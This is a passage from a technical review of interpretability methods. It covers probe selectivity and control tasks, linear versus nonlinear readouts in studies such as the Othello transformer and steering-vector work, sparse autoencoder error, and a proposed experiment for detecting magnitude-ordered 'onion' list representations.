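Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

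The method assumes that the activation vector doesn't help with random labels. But if the vector clearly identifies the word, a probe can learn any label that depends only on the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe was right 74 per cent of the time on random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. It ranked worst in the study by selectivity, but the other tests favored it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the random-label control is an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label.

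One alternative, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to measure how compactly the probe can encode the labels, which penalizes a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. Another is to design the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Early states did so more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control.

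A search for ordered storage could use the same idea. Researchers could test whether a probe reads the second token of a list by shuffling the second tokens among lists with the same length and first token.

### Word identity and word endings

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes on 25 models in six languages. The probes had to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The nonlinear probe was a network with 64 hidden units.

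In the English models, linear probes for inflection were about 90 per cent accurate or better throughout. Linear probes for the dictionary form became less accurate in later layers, falling from 86 to 51 per cent between the first and last layers of BERT Base, and from 86 to 75 per cent in Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. But the nonlinear probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one and usually less selective, so it recovered little of what the linear probe lost. In Turkish, however, the nonlinear probe was more selective in several models.

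Low selectivity is hard to interpret here. In the first layer of Llama-3-8B, the linear probe's selectivity for dictionary forms was −0.003, so it did about as well on random labels as on real ones. The researchers think surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers. But a vector that identified every word perfectly would give the same result, because knowing the word is enough to look up either label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right here.

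### When the output projection misses the answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studies when adding a direction to an activation vector changes a model's output as intended. Its "linear" score comes from the output projection, or logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. For the nonlinear score, a small trained network first corrects the vector. The table gives the best percentage score from any layer of Gemma-2-2B on prompts with a one-token answer.

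| Type of prompt | Model's own accuracy | Output projection | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 78 | 71 | 95 |
| Arithmetic | 66 | 69 | 90 |
| Changing a word | 62 | 51 | 65 |
| Analogy | 72 | 45 | 63 |
| Geography | 60 | 28 | 100 |

The output projection's best score closely tracked the largest steering effect. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, the rank correlation between them was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly in cases where the output projection scored low and the nonlinear probe scored high.

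This conclusion doesn't follow, because the output projection is only one of many possible linear readouts. Suppose a middle layer stores "France" along (1, 0), while the output matrix reads it along (0, 1). The output projection misses it, but a linear probe with the vector (1, 0) reads it perfectly. Billa also trained an ordinary linear probe, which classified more than 93 per cent of cases correctly in every layer, including those where the output projection scored zero. That accuracy doesn't prove the answer was linearly readable, because if the probe only had to separate one target answer from all the others, it could be right most of the time by always predicting "other".

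On the geography prompts, the nonlinear probe was right every time, while the model was right only 60 per cent of the time. The model may store answers that it doesn't output, but the probe may also have learned some geography itself, because it was trained on 80 per cent of the prompts.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) did use a control task. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activation vectors with and without worked examples of a task. Adding it can make the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the function vector worked, but the output projection rarely placed the right answer among its top ten tokens in any layer.

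Nadaf then trained a two-layer nonlinear probe, which recovered the answer on new inputs in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B naming a word's first letter. The output projection ranked the right letter in the top ten 8 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the nonlinear probe and 35 per cent for a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

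The control also prevented six false positives. In every model, the probe placed an object's colour among its top ten answers more than 80 per cent of the time, but the control did at least as well. Only a few colours are common, so a probe that always lists the ten most common is usually right.

Nadaf describes the five recovered answers as nonlinearly encoded, but did not try an ordinary linear probe. The study's other readout, a version of the "tuned lens", rescales and shifts each entry of the vector separately before the output projection. It can turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) only by adding a shift that it also adds to vectors that don't contain "France". Even this limited correction brought one of the five cases above Nadaf's cutoff of 10 per cent.

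The five answers that no readout recovered are not evidence of a hidden format either, because Nadaf probed vectors from runs without the function vector, and the model may compute those answers only when the function vector is present.

### The Othello case

The best-known gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes comes from the Othello transformer described in the first section, and it disappeared when researchers changed the labels. In the original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the probes labelled each square as black, white or empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, the linear probes were right 76 to 79 per cent of the time and the nonlinear probes 88 to 98 per cent.

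*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes succeeded with these labels. The next table shows how the two sets of labels are related.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
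| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

This is the same pattern as "exactly one of x and y is true". Even if a model stores whose turn it is and who owns the disc linearly, a linear probe can't combine them to get the colour. A nonlinear probe can, so it computes a fact that the model may never have stored. Nanda and colleagues also added the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" to the residual stream, and this changed the model's predicted moves as expected.

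*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes' accuracy for colour stayed at about 75 per cent in all eight layers, while their accuracy for ownership rose from 91 to 99.5 per cent. *How High Is 0.6?* reports new measurements for both kinds of probe on both sets of labels. For colour, the linear probe was right 74.5 per cent of the time and the nonlinear probe 89.2 per cent. For ownership, the gap vanished, with the linear probe at 98.6 per cent and the nonlinear probe at 98.5 per cent. The linear probe's 74.5 per cent for colour is unimpressive, because a predictor that is given who placed each disc but ignores all later flips does better.

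Changing the labels can also make an onion representation look linear. If b occurs once and the token vectors are at right angles, a linear probe for b returns 1 when b is the first token, 0.4 when it is second and 0.16 when it is third. A researcher could label these values "strength of b" and conclude that this is an ordinary feature. To find out whether the model treats strength as position, the researcher would have to change the strength and see whether the order of the output changes.

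### A small gap does not exclude an onion

In the small recurrent networks, where interventions support an onion representation, the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was tiny. The table compares Csordás and colleagues' linear probe with their nonlinear one-shot probe, which predicts all the tokens at once, and also gives the success rate of their onion edit. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

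| Network | Onion edit | Linear probe | Nonlinear one-shot probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 entries, with feedback | 83 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 entries, with feedback | 87 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 128 entries, with feedback | 89 | 31 | 55 | 24 |
| 48 entries, without feedback | 24 | 31 | 53 | 22 |
| 64 entries, without feedback | 41 | 89 | 95 | 6 |

Anyone who searched for onions by looking for large gaps would pick the wrong networks. The 128-entry network stores neighbouring tokens partly in separate directions, and the 48-entry network without feedback doesn't use an onion.

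The one-shot probe failed on vectors that the peeling probe decoded, because it had to identify every token in a single step, whereas the peeling probe could subtract the tokens it had already identified.

The scoring may overstate the failure, since a prediction counted only if the whole sequence was right. A probe that named each token correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get a nine-token sequence right only 4 per cent of the time. A search in a language model should therefore report accuracy for each position.

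### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders don't reconstruct activation vectors perfectly, and the error, which researchers call dark matter, might contain nonlinear features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measured how much of this error is linear structure that the autoencoder failed to learn. In Gemma-2-9B, general-purpose autoencoders left a substantial amount of linear structure unlearned. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text had a smaller error, but a larger share of it was nonlinear.

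"Nonlinear" here means that a linear function of the activation vector can't predict the error. The autoencoder is nonlinear and makes errors of its own, so this doesn't show that the model stores anything nonlinearly. Shi and colleagues list other possible sources of the error, including a part of the vector spread over many dimensions, and curved features that need many directions for a close fit. They also warn that researchers have used "dark matter" for several quantities that can't be compared. None of these measurements identifies an ordered list in the error.

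The error is also unlikely to contain most of an onion. An autoencoder with directions for a, b and c can rebuild a + 0.4b + 0.16c exactly, as three features with different strengths. If it may use only two features at once, it drops c, which accounts for 0.0256 of a squared length of 1.1856, or about 2 per cent. It would then appear to explain 98 per cent of the vector despite losing one of the three tokens. That token would be in the error because its contribution is small, even though its direction is linear.

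A perfect reconstruction also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct multiples of a single direction v without error. For example, two unit vectors 60 degrees from v on opposite sides add up to v, so an autoencoder could learn those two directions instead of v.

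### When any algorithm fits any network

Linear tools can miss an onion representation, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that allowing every possible nonlinear code makes the test meaningless.

They studied a common kind of intervention in which a researcher proposes an algorithm the network might use, with an intermediate variable such as whether two inputs are equal. An invertible map then converts the activation vector into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from one input's vector to another's and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

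Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect fit exists between almost any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs keep different activation vectors and that every output is reachable from some vector. The map can then use the vector to identify the input, run the proposed algorithm itself, and choose a new vector that produces the required output. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes the first assumption more plausible for trained transformers.

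The problem also arises in practice. The researchers used sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ann gave a coin to", where the next word should be "Ben". The proposed variable was the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interventions succeeded 100 per cent of the time even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only after training, and its success rose roughly as the model learned the task.

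In another experiment, the nonlinear map did poorly on names that weren't used to fit it, so testing on new items is a useful safeguard. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Restricting it to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a rotation can exploit a neuron that has no causal role in the model.

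The onion edit is far more restricted than an arbitrary map. With 30 tokens and 64 entries, it has 2,176 parameters: 30 × 64 for the token vectors and 4 × 64 for the scales. A rotation in 64 dimensions has about as many free parameters (2,016), so flexibility alone doesn't explain why the onion edit worked in these networks and copying single positions did not. But the onion edit also worked in wide networks with separate directions, so a search in a large model would need a stricter version.

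### Designing a conclusive search

A good test would make the model pass several ordered items through one vector. The model could read a list of unrelated tokens, such as (fox, lamp, rain), followed by a marker, and then repeat the list. Attention would normally fetch each token from its own position, so the researchers would block positions after the marker from attending to the list, forcing the information to pass through the marker.

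The marker still has a different vector in each layer, and the model could spread the list across them. To force the whole list through one vector, the researchers would choose a layer after which the marker can't attend to the list. They would also block later positions from attending to the marker before that layer.

A pretrained model may fail this task because its training never required it to work this way. Further training could help, but the experiment would then show what a transformer can learn, not what the original model does. Pure state-space models are easier to test because their fixed-size state already forces them to compress. For both kinds of model, the lists should vary in length, because the recurrent networks sometimes used shared directions even when they had room for separate ones.

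The search also needs a form of onion that makes precise predictions. Researchers could estimate each token's vector from one-item lists and the scale of the second position from two-item lists. Scales here are relative to the first token, because normalization and list length may change the overall size. If the second token's scale is 0.4, a pure onion with a constant factor predicts 0.16 for the third and 0.064 for the fourth. Researchers could then test longer lists without fitting anything new, including lists of tokens they had not used to estimate the scales.

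The most informative intervention would swap the order of two tokens by changing only the sizes of their vectors. Let a and b be the vectors the network produces when each token is the only item in a list. An onion representation stores the list (a, b) as a + 0.4b. Adding 0.6(b − a) gives 0.4a + b, which is the code for (b, a).

A code with separate directions for each position gives a different result. It stores the list as a₁ + b₂, where the subscripts mark the positions. One-item lists supply only the first-position directions, so the same edit gives 0.4a₁ + 0.6b₁ + b₂. Now b is stronger than a in the first position and is still in the second, so the model should output (b, b).

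| Test on the list (a, b) | Pure onion | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the second token | Fails | Succeeds |
| Copying the second position's directions from another list | Fails | Succeeds |
| Strength of b, measured along its direction from one-item lists | 0.4 | About 0 |
| Output after adding 0.6(b − a) | (b, a) | (b, b) |

A real network may lie between these two columns, as the spiral in the LSTM does. The researchers should therefore also fit a spiral and overlapping directions, give each form a similar number of adjustable values, and compare them on new lists. They should judge every edit by the model's output. Li and Subramani judged their steering experiments by whether a probe's answer changed, which doesn't show that the model's behaviour would change.

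Researchers should run the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. If they find an equally good code there, training did not produce it. This check is especially important for state-space models, where older tokens can fade even before training. An untrained state might therefore look like an onion, but the network could not turn it into the right output.

A search that finds nothing means little unless the same method can find an onion that the researchers have planted. They could add a + 0.4b + 0.16c to the marker's vector and train a small extra module to read it by peeling. The search method should then recover the order without being given the directions or the factor. The researchers should also plant a code with separate directions, to check that the method doesn't misclassify it as an onion.

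Csordás and colleagues made a similar check in the opposite direction. Their token-pair edit failed in the 64-entry networks with feedback but worked in those without it, so small width alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

Planted codes would also show how many layers of an onion code the method can detect. Suppose the vector's other contents typically disturb each reading by 0.05. The third token, at 0.16, is about three times as large as this noise, but the fourth, at 0.064, is barely larger, so a search could detect only about three tokens in a single vector.
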